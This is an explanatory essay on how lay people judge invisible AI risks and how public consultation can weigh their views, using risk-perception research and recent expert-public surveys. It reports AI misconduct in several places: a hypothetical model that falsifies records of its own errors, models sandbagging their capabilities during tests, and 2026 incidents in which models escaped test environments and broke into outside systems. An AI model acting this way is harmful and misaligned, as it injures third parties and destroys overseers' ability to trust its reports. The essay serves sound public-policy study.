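# Weighing lay stakeholder input on AI risks the public cannot directly perceive

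## Consulting people about AI risks they cannot observe

Public consultation on AI risk means asking people outside the technical field which dangers from AI they would accept, and on what terms, before a company or government decides. Experts often reduce risk to the probability and size of a loss, while lay people also consider features such as who controls the hazard and whether the burden falls fairly. Many of the harms that worry AI researchers are imperceptible risks, which the people exposed to them cannot detect or check through their own experience. People consulted about these risks have to judge them from other people's reports alone.

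Suppose a city's housing office wants to use a company's new AI model to sort applications and draft decisions. The city council asks a panel of 24 residents for a yes or no on whether the company may go ahead. The residents try the model for an afternoon and find it polite, quick and mostly right, and it would look the same if they tried it for a month. But specialist testers, who spent weeks building artificial situations to provoke misbehavior, found that in 3 of every 1,000 test runs the model made a mistake and then altered the record of what it had done. The residents can't repeat those tests, and they can't tell whether the result means thirty altered records a year, in an office that handles 10,000 applications, or none at all. The testers may not be sure either.

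AI companies' published policies barely provide for a panel of this kind. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the safety policies of twelve developers against 65 criteria. One criterion was whether the company seeks outside guidance or public input when it sets the level of risk it will tolerate. Nearly all the companies scored zero on it, and Google DeepMind scored 10% for drawing on published research and industry forums.

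### Why the risk is out of sight

The residents cannot see the hazard in the housing office because its cause sits inside a technical system. Neighbours of a nuclear plant are in much the same position. They cannot see a faulty valve from the road, and even the engineers have to look for dangerous combinations on paper. Fischhoff's *Risk*, a 1989 guide to risk controversies, describes the fault trees they use, which are diagrams of the events that must occur for a particular accident to happen. Stelling and colleagues point out that an advanced AI system, unlike a valve, might conceal dangerous capabilities from the people testing it, which researchers call sandbagging. A clean test result therefore shows how the model behaved during the test but is weaker evidence of what it can do.

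Other risks are hard to observe because their effects are delayed. In *Environmental Risk and Democratic Process*, Daniel Fiorino, a policy adviser at the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), wrote that the effects of chemical hazards may take decades to appear, and that cause and effect are then hard to establish. A plausible AI counterpart is an organisation that hands its decisions to models one at a time. Each step is harmless, but after ten years no employee is left who could do the work or overrule the models. Someone who experienced only one of those years would have nothing to report.

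Some harms have no precedent. Until the 1970s nobody had experience of an industrial gas thinning the ozone layer. The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland predicted it in 1974 from the chemistry of the gases then used in spray cans and refrigerators, and British scientists reported the hole over Antarctica only in 1985. For AI, the standard example is a loss of human control over autonomous systems. Stelling and colleagues contrast this with industries such as aviation, which built up their safety practices by learning from accidents, because an irreversible or global harm would leave nobody in a position to learn. Experts have no past cases to study either, so their advantage over the public differs from the one they have with valves.

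Other harms are spread so thinly that only statistics reveal them. Airborne arsenic and radon, a radioactive gas that seeps into houses from the ground, both cause lung cancers that look like any other lung cancer. In 1983 the EPA estimated that arsenic emissions from a copper smelter near Tacoma, Washington, would cause about four new lung cancers a year, but no family could have known whether a relative's cancer was one of the four. AI can similarly make people slightly more suspicious of everything they read without causing any of them an identifiable injury. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) counts the erosion of trust, along with manipulation, among "diffuse societal harms".

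Finally, someone may have the evidence but not share it. Fischhoff noted that people who have the relevant information about a hazard often refuse to share it, because it might give away trade secrets or turn public opinion against them. An AI developer usually owns the model, the tests and the results. None of the twelve companies that Stelling and colleagues examined had committed to not interfering with outside evaluators' findings, and none had published probability and severity scores for the dangers it models. Unlike the other obstacles described here, this one could be removed immediately if those who hold the evidence published it.

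One risk can have several of these features. The housing model's behaviour has a hidden cause, the company holds most of the evidence, and any harm would fall on a few applicants a year who would never learn why they lost their place in the queue.

The public's inability to perceive a risk does not by itself cause conflict. *Understanding Risk*, a 1996 report by a committee of the US National Research Council, describes a "central dilemma" of risk decisions in a democracy: good decisions need detailed science, but neither the officials who make them nor the people who live with them are experts in it. The committee observed that this dilemma had caused little trouble in airline safety or in food and drug regulation, where few citizens understand the technology but most trust the institutions. It was acute for radioactive waste and toxic chemicals, where many participants distrusted the experts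 and the agencies. Part of the difference may be that plane crashes are public, so anyone can follow the accident record without knowing how a turbine works. The Tacoma residents had no such record, and the housing panel does not have one either.

### Who takes part

An expert is someone with specialist knowledge of a particular question, which has to be stated. An engineer who trains AI models is an expert on training them, but that does not make the engineer an expert on what they will do to a housing office, or to a society over twenty years. As Fischhoff put it, even very accomplished scientists are lay people on the parts of a risk debate that lie outside their training. In *Risk Perceptions*, a 1997 review of expert and lay judgments, Bostrom writes that specialists, unlike others, know how often things happen in their field, by what mechanism, and where to look for more information.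 This often makes their predictions in that field much more reliable than uninformed ones.

A lay person has no specialist training in the question at hand but may still know things that bear on it. Webler and Tuler (1998), in *How To Do Environmental Decision Making*, were wary of equating "expert" with "scientist", because community members' knowledge of local conditions is also a kind of expertise. Suppose one of the 24 residents used to work in the housing office. She has never read a model evaluation, but she knows that nobody there opens the records the model altered unless an applicant appeals, and that few applicants do. The testers had assumed that staff would catch a false entry within days, so her remark changes the estimate of the danger.

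A stakeholder is a person or group affected by a decision, whether organised or not. *Stakeholder and Citizen Roles in Public Deliberation* (Kahane, Loptson and colleagues, 2013) examines a narrower usage, common in government, in which "stakeholder" means a representative of an organised group and everyone else is a citizen. The narrower usage is risky where harms are imperceptible, because people rarely organise against a harm they have not noticed. The National Academies specified that affected parties "need not be aware of the possible harm" and reserved the term "interested parties" for those who decide to get involved.

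The groups left for a council to invite have quite different strengths. Organised stakeholders, such as a tenants' union or the company itself, have staff and prepared arguments, and they can sue. Fiorino complained that participation at the national level in the US had become limited almost entirely to such groups, which favoured those with money and the power to obstruct. Randomly chosen citizens have no prepared position to defend. Fiorino's example was the citizens' panel, modelled on the jury, whose members hear and question experts for two days or more before making recommendations. In 1984, five regional panels in Minnesota studied how farming affected water quality, and each sent three members to a statewide panel that advised the legislature.

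Affected people whom no organisation represents are the easiest to miss, and random selection does not reliably find them. If one resident in fifty is applying for housing, a panel of 24 drawn by lot will contain no applicants about 62% of the time. The council would have to reserve seats for applicants, and to do that it must already know who could be harmed.

Consultation is any procedure in which a decision-maker asks others for their views before deciding. *A Typology of Public Engagement Mechanisms* uses the word more narrowly, classifying procedures by the direction in which information flows. Information flows from the sponsor to the public in communication, from the public to the sponsor in consultation, and both ways in participation. A two-day panel with expert witnesses is participation under this typology, but it is still consultation in the broad sense because the council makes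 the decision. Fiorino, who favoured citizens' panels, thought it neither legally possible nor desirable to let a randomly selected group make the decision.

### Three reasons for asking, and three tests

In 1990 Fiorino set out three reasons for consulting the public about risk, and much of the later literature has adopted them. The substantive reason is that consultation may improve the decision, because people outside the field notice problems and know facts that specialists miss. Fiorino made the stronger claim that lay judgments about risk are as sound as those of experts. The normative reason is that people have a right to a say in decisions that affect them, whether or not their input improves those decisions. The instrumental reason is that consultation may build acceptance of the decision and so reduce conflict and lawsuits. Webler and Tuler noted that opponents of public involvement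 argue on the same three grounds. One example is the concern, which the National Academies discussed, that lay people will bring delay and confusion to technical discussions.

Officials tend to cite all three reasons at once, as if one well-run event could serve them all, but each implies its own test of success. *Inserting the Public into Science* (Douglas, 2005) lays out these tests: whether more of the relevant information entered the decision, whether the decision became more legitimate, and whether people accepted it in practice. A process can pass one test and fail another. In the 1970s, the US Army Corps of Engineers opened the planning of its projects to the public and expected agreement to follow. According to Fiorino, people rated the process highly but still opposed the projects, and the Corps then lost much of its interest in open planning. The programme had done rather well on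 the normative test of legitimacy, but the Corps had evidently been judging it by the instrumental test of acceptance.

Tacoma did worse. The best available control equipment would cut the estimate from four cancers a year to about one, but requiring it would close a smelter on which the local economy depended. The EPA held three public workshops, explained how it had estimated the risk, and split the audience into discussion groups. A survey found that participants were still not especially well informed about the health risks afterwards, which is a poor sign on the substantive test. Residents also had no share in the authority to decide. One unplanned gain was that people on nearby Vashon Island, who breathed the emissions but didn't depend on the smelter for work, grew more sympathetic to those who did. The test of acceptance never took place because the smelter closed in 1985 for economic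 reasons.

The reason for consulting people also determines who is invited. According to Wesselink, Paavola and colleagues in *Rationales for public participation in environmental policy and governance*, an organiser with normative reasons invites everyone with a stake, one with substantive reasons invites people with additional knowledge, and one with instrumental reasons invites those who could block the decision or must carry it out. In the housing case, the first would invite the applicants, the second the former employee, and the third the tenants' union. Wesselink and colleagues concluded from 43 interviews with environmental professionals in eleven European countries that instrumental reasons dominate in practice, along with a fourth kind they call legalistic, where officials consult only because a rule requires it.

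Two of these tests, whether consultation improved the decision and whether people accept the result, are harder to trust when the risk is imperceptible. A council may wait years to learn whether its panel improved a decision, because a good decision and a lucky one look alike until the harm arrives, and even then people may not be able to recognise it. Acceptance comes too easily, because residents who cannot see a harm may be content with a decision that exposes them to it. A company that measures success by the absence of complaints would then score best on the hazards people are least able to notice.

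### What deference discards

How often the model will alter records in a working office is a factual question. How many altered records are acceptable in exchange for faster service, and whether housing applicants should bear the harm, are value questions. Philosophers including Douglas dispute how cleanly the two kinds of question can be separated, but the National Academies gave a clear example of one that analysis cannot settle: whether a 30% lifetime cancer risk to one person is better or worse than a 15% risk to each of two people.

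Radon illustrates the problem with always deferring to either experts or the public. In a 1987 EPA study, which Bostrom reports, experts ranked indoor radon and workers' exposure to chemicals at the top of a list of 31 environmental problems. Opinion polls from about the same time put chemical waste and water pollution first and indoor air much lower. A government that followed only the polls would neglect what the experts judged the larger danger. Yet the polls reflected more than a mistake about numbers. In *Technical and Democratic Values in Risk Analysis*, Fiorino (1989) argued that people who worry more about a waste site than about radon are using other criteria: whether the risk is fairly distributed, whether the community can control its source, and whether the institution in charge deserves trust. (Psychologists have studied related features since the 1970s under the names dread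 and unknown risk.) A government that followed only the experts' ranking would discard those criteria without examining them.

AI developers currently rely heavily on their own experts, but their decisions still involve value judgments, which often go unstated. As Stelling and colleagues read it, OpenAI's policy counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, but leaves unclear what probability of such harm the company would accept. Someone has to choose that probability, if only by deciding which safeguards are enough. If the city council leaves its question entirely to the testers, it will get the best available estimate of how often the model alters its records, along with the testers' own opinion of how often is too often. The 24 residents could set that limit themselves, but if they decided the whole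 question alone, they would have no way to check how often the alterations happen.

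## How people judge hazards they cannot see

The 24 residents will have opinions about the housing model even though they cannot see inside it. Most people have views on pesticides and radiation without ever noticing harm from either, and psychologists have tried to explain such views since the 1970s. They mainly use the psychometric method, in which they measure how risky people think a hazard is and then look for features of the hazard that predict those judgments.

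### From ratings to two factors

Researchers ask people to rate a long list of hazards for overall riskiness and on separate scales for particular characteristics, such as how voluntary the exposure is or how long the harm takes to appear. They average the ratings for each hazard and check which characteristics are correlated across hazards. If the hazards rated as involuntary are nearly always the ones rated as uncontrollable, the two scales carry much the same information, and a single number could replace both. A statistical procedure called factor analysis finds a few such numbers, or factors, that together reproduce most of the correlations. The researchers then name each factor based on the characteristics that go into it.

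*Rating the Risks*, a 1979 paper by the psychologists Paul Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein, compared how three lay groups and a group of risk experts rated the risk of 30 activities and technologies. The lay groups were members of the League of Women Voters, college students and members of a business group called the Active Club. Participants gave the least risky item a 10 and scored the others in proportion, so a 200 meant twenty times as risky. The League members and the students ranked nuclear power first, the Active Club ranked it eighth and the experts ranked it twentieth. The experts thought X-rays, surgery and swimming were riskier than the lay groups did.

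Mistakes about death tolls explain less of the lay groups' risk ratings than one might expect. In *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980), students and League members estimated yearly US deaths from 41 causes. They overestimated the rare causes and underestimated the common ones, but their estimates put the causes in roughly the right order. In the study of 30 hazards, the League members and students even gave nuclear power the lowest death toll for an average year, while rating it the riskiest item. They must have meant something more than yearly deaths by "risk". The experts apparently meant only yearly deaths, since their risk ratings followed the technical estimates of deaths very closely.

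Lay people's risk ratings partly reflected how many deaths they expected in the worst case. Almost 40% of respondents expected nuclear power to kill more than 10,000 people in a disastrous year, and over a quarter expected 100,000 or more. The US government's Reactor Safety Study had put the worst credible accident at 3,300 prompt deaths, with odds of about two million to one against it in any year. This is a factual disagreement, and either side could be badly wrong. But lay people's answers about how much they dreaded a hazard, and how likely a mishap was to kill, also helped to predict their risk ratings. Together with the death estimates for normal and disastrous years, those answers predicted the League members' and students' ratings almost perfectly. The experts' ratings were unrelated to any of the nine characteristics in the study.

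Slovic's *Perception of risk* (1987), a review in *Science*, extended the analysis to 81 hazards and 18 characteristics. Two factors again explained most of the variation in the ratings. Dread risk combines lack of control, catastrophic potential, fatal consequences and an unfair distribution of risks and benefits. Unknown risk combines being unobservable, new, delayed in its effects and poorly understood by science. Radioactive waste scored high on both factors, while microwave ovens scored high on unknown risk but low on dread.

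The higher a hazard scored on dread, the riskier people thought it was and the more strictly they wanted it regulated. The unknown factor had a much weaker link with both. Invisibility is part of the unknown factor, so on this evidence, being unable to see a hazard adds little to people's fear of it.

### Alarm about nuclear waste, calm about radon

People react very differently to radon and nuclear waste, although both give off radiation that nobody can see or feel, and both can cause cancers that appear decades later. The EPA attributes about 21,000 lung cancer deaths a year in the United States to radon, yet it has been hard to interest householders in testing for it. Nuclear waste shipments alarm people along the route. The political scientist Howard Margolis observed in *A New Account of Expert/Lay Conflicts of Risk Intuition* (1997) that the public still found the idea of shipping nuclear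 waste new and frightening after tens of thousands of shipments around the world with no notable accident.

The dread factor fits this contrast fairly well because it includes control and fairness, which Fiorino thought explained people's greater worry about waste sites. A householder can buy a radon test kit and ventilate the basement, but someone else decides where the waste goes, and electricity users elsewhere got the benefits. Radon also kills people one at a time, while the word "nuclear" makes people think of bombs. Slovic and colleagues drew a similar contrast between nuclear power and medical X-rays. The radiation risks are comparable, but people do not dread X-rays and often underestimate their risk. The three psychologists attributed this difference to nuclear power's association with weapons.

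People who cannot see a hazard lack the experience that might correct either reaction. A family living with radon sees an ordinary living room and concludes that nothing is wrong. A family living near a waste route also sees nothing, but it can take the absence of visible harm as a sign that the harm is hidden. The housing applicants could have either reaction to altered records, depending on what else they think of the council and the company.

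### Memory, feeling and trust

People with no experience of a hazard have to judge how common it is by how easily they can recall or imagine examples, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. This usually works because common events are easier to recall, but news coverage can mislead people. In the studies that Slovic and colleagues describe, people judged murder to be about as common a cause of death as stroke, which killed about 11 times as many Americans. Two newspapers on opposite coasts carried about three times as many articles on murders as on deaths from disease, although disease killed almost 100 times as many people. Even with true death rates held constant, people's estimates correlated at 0.89 and 0.85 with the number of deaths the two papers reported. The influence could run both ways, since editors also print what readers already care about.

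Because of the availability heuristic, an attempt to reassure people about a risk can alarm them instead. Slovic and colleagues imagined an engineer who defends burying nuclear waste in a salt bed by listing the ways the waste might escape and explaining why each is improbable. Listeners may leave thinking they had never realised so many things could go wrong.

A list of risks can completely hide the ones it leaves out. In one experiment, students looked at a diagram of the reasons a car might fail to start and estimated how often each was to blame. Some saw a version with three of the six main categories missing. To account for the gap, they should have raised the share for "all other problems" from about 8% to 47%, but they only doubled it. Professional mechanics with some 15 years' experience did almost as badly, so knowing a subject well gives little protection against an incomplete list.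 A housing panel whose briefing covered only slow replies and rude answers would probably not notice that it left out altered records.

Feelings about a technology also shape judgments of its risk. Risky activities often bring large benefits, which is why people tolerate them, but people tend to judge activities they consider highly beneficial to be safe. *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* (Melissa Finucane, Ali Alhakami and colleagues, 2000) proposed that people judge both risk and benefit from a general feeling of liking or disliking. When participants read that nuclear power had large benefits, many rated its risks lower, although the text had not discussed risks. Time pressure strengthened this inverse link between perceived risk and perceived benefit. The residents who spent a pleasant afternoon with a quick and polite housing model may well rate it as less likely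 to falsify records, even though its politeness is no evidence of that.

Trust can also take the place of knowledge. In *Perception of Hazards* (2000), Michael Siegrist and George Cvetkovich asked 91 people about 25 hazards. When participants knew little about a hazard, those who trusted the authorities in charge saw much less risk and more benefit, but when participants knew a lot, trust made no significant difference. A consultation about a risk people cannot perceive therefore partly measures how much they trust whoever manages it. Relying on trust is reasonable up to a point. A resident who cannot inspect an AI model can still ask whether the company has hidden problems before. The answer is relevant evidence about the company's general conduct, but a trustworthy company can still have a dangerous model.

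Margolis suspected that the trust explanation often reversed cause and effect. Polls in the 1990s showed that trust in government and business was falling, but trust in doctors and scientists remained high. Yet distinguished panels of doctors and scientists failed to reassure the public about hazards such as nuclear waste. Perhaps, Margolis argued, people already found the reassuring message unbelievable and so distrusted whoever delivered it. If that is right, a council that brought in a more trusted messenger would be disappointed.

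### How a risk grows or fades as news travels

Most of what people know about an invisible hazard comes to them through other people. *The Social Amplification of Risk* (Kasperson, Renn and colleagues, 1988) compares this process to a signal passing through relay stations. Scientists, agencies, journalists, campaign groups and friends each receive information about a risk, drop part of it, add an interpretation and pass it on. By the end, the risk may look larger or smaller. People then respond by protesting, selling their houses or demanding new rules, and those responses have harmful effects of their own, which also become news.

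Information about a hazard can intensify concern in several ways. Repeated coverage, even when it is balanced, keeps people's attention on one hazard and away from others. Public disputes between experts make people doubt that anyone understands the danger. People remember dramatic details, such as the report during the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant that a hydrogen bubble might blow the top off the reactor. Wording also matters, because "dump" and "disposal facility" have different associations.

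Three Mile Island is the standard case of amplification. The radiation it released probably killed no one, but the accident ruined the utility that ran the plant and brought the whole industry stricter regulation and more public opposition. The effects can also reach firms uninvolved in the original problem. After Switzerland destroyed 200 tonnes of contaminated Vacherin Mont d'Or cheese, worldwide sales of the cheese, including those of rival French producers, fell by more than 25%. Kasperson and colleagues give radon as their example of the opposite process, attenuation, in which a well-documented hazard attracts little interest.

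The filtering of risk information can start with the experts. In 1984 the EPA was assessing ethylene dibromide, a chemical used to fumigate grain and soil and also present in leaded petrol. The public was very worried about contaminated food and groundwater, so the agency concentrated on those routes of exposure, although it knew that petrol emissions were also a significant source. Politicians and the press heard about cancer from food and water but hardly anything about exposure through the air.

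"Amplification" implies an original signal of the right strength. Kasperson and colleagues denied that any "true" risk exists apart from the social response, but they used the experts' estimate as the baseline in their own examples. Without that baseline, nobody could call radon an attenuated risk. They also admitted that they could not yet predict which risks society would amplify and which it would attenuate. The framework is more useful as a checklist than as a way to make predictions, and a council could use it to ask who had already filtered the information its panel was about to hear.

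### Groups that see different dangers

Two people can receive the same information about a hazard and still disagree, partly because they belong to different groups. Cultural cognition is the idea that people tend to credit evidence that fits the values of those around them. Dan Kahan and colleagues tested it in *The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy on perceived climate change risks* (2012), a survey of about 1,500 American adults. The respondents who knew the most science and handled numbers best were further apart on climate change than the rest, whereas they should have converged on what scientists think if ignorance caused the disagreement. Higher scores went with slightly more concern among people with egalitarian and communal values, and with less concern among those who favoured hierarchy and individual freedom.

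In Kahan and colleagues' explanation, one person's opinion has no noticeable effect on the climate, so being wrong about it does that person no harm, but disagreeing with friends and coworkers can do a good deal of harm. People with better reasoning skills are then better at defending their group's position. The explanation applies especially well to risks people cannot perceive, because people with mistaken views about climate change have no experience to correct them in the way a frightening day at the beach might correct mistaken views about swimming.

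Risk judgments differ by race and gender as well as by values. Flynn, Slovic and Mertz (1994), in *Gender, Race, and Perception of Environmental Health Risks*, surveyed 1,275 white and 217 nonwhite Americans. White women saw much higher risks than white men did, but nonwhite men and women gave similar answers. A biological difference between men and women could not easily produce that pattern. People also disagree about which victims deserve protection, and better statistics would not settle that disagreement. Friedman (2014), in *Priorities for Preventive Action*, examined Americans' reactions to 100 public risks and concluded that judgments about victims explained their priorities better than mistakes about the size of the danger did.

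AI risk did not divide Americans along political lines at first, but it has begun to. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned in 2023 that AI could end humanity. By 2026, 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives were. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans called AI's risks very serious in September. These gaps look like the start of the pattern Kahan and colleagues described, but they do not show that group loyalty is the cause.

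*Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (Rafe, Baitullah and Das, 2026) sorted 5,255 Americans into four types by their answers to nine questions about AI. The largest type, at 43%, was concerned but pragmatic, and another 29% showed "extreme alarm". People who worried more about AI also rated speeding, drunk driving and other dangers on local roads as more severe. The researchers read this as evidence that an underlying worldview shapes both judgments. A simpler explanation that would fit equally well is that some people worry more than others about everything or just choose stronger answers in surveys.

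### What the correlations leave open

The psychometric results mostly describe averages, which makes them look more impressive than they are. The psychologist Lennart Sjöberg pointed out in *Factors in Risk Perception* (2000) that the dread and unknown factors explain most of the variation between hazards' average ratings but only about a fifth to a quarter of the variation between individual ratings. Both figures can be correct because averaging over hundreds of people removes the disagreement between them. Suppose the average ratings of different hazards have a variance of 1, of which dread explains 0.8, and individuals' disagreement about each hazard adds a variance of 3, of which dread explains none. Dread then explains 80% of the variation in the averages but only 20% (0.8 out of 4) of the variation in individual ratings. The two factors can help predict which hazards will worry a country,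 but they are little help in predicting what any one of the 24 residents will think.

Margolis's more basic objection was that the correlation between the ratings and perceived risk does not show which causes which. People who already feel that something is dangerous may then describe it as involuntary, unfamiliar and unfair. Driving, for instance, feels voluntary, although most commuters have little choice about it and nobody chooses to meet a drunk driver. Margolis thought the dread scale was especially uninformative, because dreading a hazard is hardly different from finding it very risky. He also noticed that a standard list of 19 factors behind public concern left out expected harm, although people who are asked why they are worried nearly always begin by saying that the thing is dangerous.

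His own account was that people's reactions depend on whether they notice the danger, the benefit they would lose by avoiding it, or both. If they notice both, they weigh the two and usually listen to experts. If they notice only the danger, they want more and more precaution. If they notice only the benefit, they see precautions as wasteful, and if they notice neither, they leave the matter to others. A case from the 1970s supports this account. The US Food and Drug Administration proposed a ban on saccharin, an artificial sweetener that counted as a carcinogen by the agency's usual standards, and the public put intense pressure on Congress to stop it. A synthetic chemical with a suspected link to cancer ought to have frightened people, but dieters could see exactly what they would lose under the ban.

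The experiment by Finucane and colleagues shows some causation, because the researchers chose what each participant read. But it does not show which theory is right, since telling people about the benefits of nuclear power may make them like it more, or may just remind them what they would lose by giving it up. For the housing panel, Margolis's scheme predicts that residents will find the testers overly cautious after an afternoon with the model, because they will have seen the benefit and none of the danger. They could start to weigh the benefit against the danger only after someone had explained the altered records.

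### What people notice about AI failures

Generative AI, which produces text and images on request, is new and hard for its users to control, so it should score fairly high on both psychometric factors. But people encounter it every day through its answers, and this affects which of its failures they know about. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026), in *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, gave 960 Americans scenarios about a fictional chatbot named Waso. They based the 24 scenarios on publicly reported incidents to illustrate 12 kinds of failure, and had eight specialists check them. In one, a person cooking for a friend with a nut allergy asks Waso for nut-free recipes.

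Li and colleagues found that participants widely knew about failures that appear in the output, such as made-up facts, but were often unaware of failures that began earlier, when a developer collected data improperly or made a poor choice about design or release. This resembles the car experiment, in that people leave a category they never see out of their estimate. But participants came up with a wide range of possible harms once they had a concrete situation to think about, whereas earlier research had suggested that people knew of only a few. Some of the apparent ignorance may therefore have come from asking people about AI risk in the abstract.

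The study left out AI's demands on resources such as energy because these do not usually show up in a single exchange with a chatbot. That was sensible for a survey built on scenarios, but it means that the method works least well for harms that no single user could observe. A scenario could easily include the altered housing records, but not an organisation gradually becoming dependent on its models over ten years.

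### The 2026 break-ins as signals

Some accidents change opinion far more than their damage would suggest. Slovic's explanation is that people treat an accident as a signal about what else may happen. They learn little from a train crash that kills many people, because crashes are a familiar risk of rail travel. But they may take a small accident in a poorly understood system as a sign that nobody has it under control.

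People often have good reason to react more strongly to an accident with a new technology than to one with a familiar technology, because less was known about the new technology's risk beforehand. A simple rule for estimating the chance of an accident from a short record is to add one to the number of accidents and two to the number of trials, then divide the first by the second. If 10,000 train journeys have produced 10 accidents, an eleventh on the next journey raises the estimate from about 0.11% to 0.12%. If a new technology has had 10 trials and no accidents, an accident on the eleventh trial nearly doubles the estimate, from about 8% to 15%.

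Several AI accidents in the summer of 2026 look like strong signals. OpenAI disclosed on July 21 that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Anthropic published that post on July 30, after finding that its own Claude models had broken into the systems of three outside organisations. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) added a fourth incident in September. In all four of Anthropic's incidents, the company had given a model a hacking exercise and told it that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it.

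The worst case involved Claude Mythos 5, which uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database. Throughout, the model kept writing in its reasoning that the environment was a simulation, despite clear evidence that it was not. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures and said the models seemed to believe their targets were simulated. By September, after closer analysis, it had concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards that belief and that they had acted recklessly. Anthropic also said it should not have relied so heavily on what Claude said it believed.

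Kasperson and colleagues listed events likely to send a strong signal, along with the message people take from each, and several match this case. When waste leaks out of a hazardous site, people conclude that the managers are not in control. The parallel here is that Anthropic learned only in August of a break-in that happened in January. People take a scientific dispute as a sign that the experts do not understand the hazard, and a company that changes its explanation within two months may leave the same impression. They take resignations "in conscience" as a sign that managers are hiding something, and an Anthropic researcher resigned in September over concerns that AI could eventually threaten humanity's existence.

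How serious the incidents look also depends on which number people hear, and a news story may have room for only one. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts of its models' work and found no further incidents of similar or greater severity, which makes such behaviour seem extremely rare. But when it recreated the conditions of one incident in a simulation, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The search result largely reflects how rarely models got into that situation, while the simulation rates show how often they acted harmfully once they were in it. A resident deciding whether to trust the housing model would need both.

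Polls do not yet show how much the disclosures changed opinion. Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026) reports a Reuters/Ipsos survey of 1,277 adults, ending on September 20, in which 39% said AI was having a negative effect on society, up from 36% a month earlier. The poll had a margin of error of 3 points. If the August poll had the same margin, the margin on the change is about 4 points, so the rise could be chance. Both polls were also taken after the July disclosures, so neither measured earlier opinion.

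Public opinion of AI was worsening before the break-ins became public. Bloomberg's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reports a Quinnipiac University poll from March in which 55% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, 11 points more than in April 2025. Gallup (2026) also found that Americans' attitudes towards AI had worsened after two years of improvement, most sharply among young adults. The best baseline comes from the Annenberg Public Policy Center, which put the same core questions to about 1,300 people in the spring and again between June 16 and July 19, ending two days before OpenAI's announcement (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Another round would allow a before-and-after comparison, but it would not separate the effect of the break-ins from the effects of the September resignation and the companies' own calls for slower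 development, which 69% of the Reuters/Ipsos respondents said they had followed.

People may also have taken a different message from the news than AI researchers did. The Mythos 5 case worries researchers because a model ignored evidence that it was doing real damage. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on September 30, 73% of respondents were concerned about a potential threat to human survival. But Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at the university, said Americans were "much more worried" about people using AI to harm others.

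## Where experts and the public disagree about AI

Surveys that ask experts and the public the same questions about AI usually find the experts more optimistic. For example, Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, questioned both groups in the summer and autumn of 2024 for *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Rossi (2026), in *When experts and the public see AI differently*, gives the samples as 5,410 US adults and 1,013 AI experts. Pew found that 47% of the experts were more excited than concerned about the growing use of AI in daily life, compared with 11% of the public, while 51% of the public were more concerned than excited, compared with 15% of the experts. The National CIO Review's *Report Reveals Experts and Public See the AI Future Differently* highlights Pew's finding that 56% of experts but only 17% of the public expected AI to have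 a positive impact on the United States over the next 20 years.

The two groups agreed about some dangers. In both, 55% were very or extremely concerned about bias, and about two-thirds about people getting inaccurate information from AI. Both were more worried that the government would regulate AI too little than too much. But 56% of the public were very or extremely concerned about jobs, compared with only 25% of the experts.

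A German study went into more detail. Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2025), in *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public*, surveyed about 1,100 members of the German public and 119 academic AI experts, most of them in Germany. The journal *AI & Society* published the study in April 2026 as *Charting the AI perception gap* (2026). Each participant read 15 of 71 one-line scenarios about what AI might do within ten years, from driving cars to destroying humanity. They rated each scenario for likelihood, risk, benefit and overall value. The preprint gives these averages, on a scale from −100 to +100:

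| | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 25.2 | 12.7 |
| Risk | 19.3 | 34.7 |
| Benefit | 15.3 | −5.2 |
| Overall value | −4.0 | −19.7 |

The experts' average value rating was also slightly negative, partly because the list included many grim scenarios. The two groups ranked the 71 scenarios in much the same order, with a correlation of 0.86 between their average value ratings.

The most recent comparison comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which repeatedly surveys AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and policy researchers, along with superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate short-term forecasts) and members of the public. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers the panel's eighth wave, conducted from April 20 to May 11, 2026. The public expected slower progress and less benefit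 than the experts did. While 57.5% of experts and 69.8% of superforecasters expected AI's overall impact on the United States over the next 20 years to be positive, 42% of the public did. About two-thirds of both experts and the public thought AI would make people worse at forming meaningful relationships.

### Taking the gap apart

Experts and the public can differ in their overall attitude to AI for several reasons, which call for different remedies. More tests of the housing model could settle a disagreement about how often it alters records, but not one about how much those alterations matter.

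Part of the gap is about forecasts. The German experts thought most of the scenarios were likelier than the public did, but for the most extreme scenarios it was the other way round. They gave AI destroying humanity a likelihood rating of −76, while the public gave it −20. For AI that humans can no longer control, the ratings were −24 and +18. Only about 25 experts rated any one scenario, so small differences mean little, but these are probably too large to be chance. The ratings are not probabilities, and a −20 does not mean that the public saw a 40% chance of extinction. (How people answer questions about remote possibilities depends heavily on the format.)

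The public in the panel survey expected slower AI progress than experts and superforecasters did. Participants forecast when AI would be able to complete software tasks that take human experts eight hours, with an 80% success rate. The median answer was 2030 for experts, 2028 for superforecasters and 2037 for the public. Asked how long the longest tasks AI could complete at that success rate would be by the end of 2026, the public gave a median answer of three hours. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR, which runs this benchmark, reported that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes.

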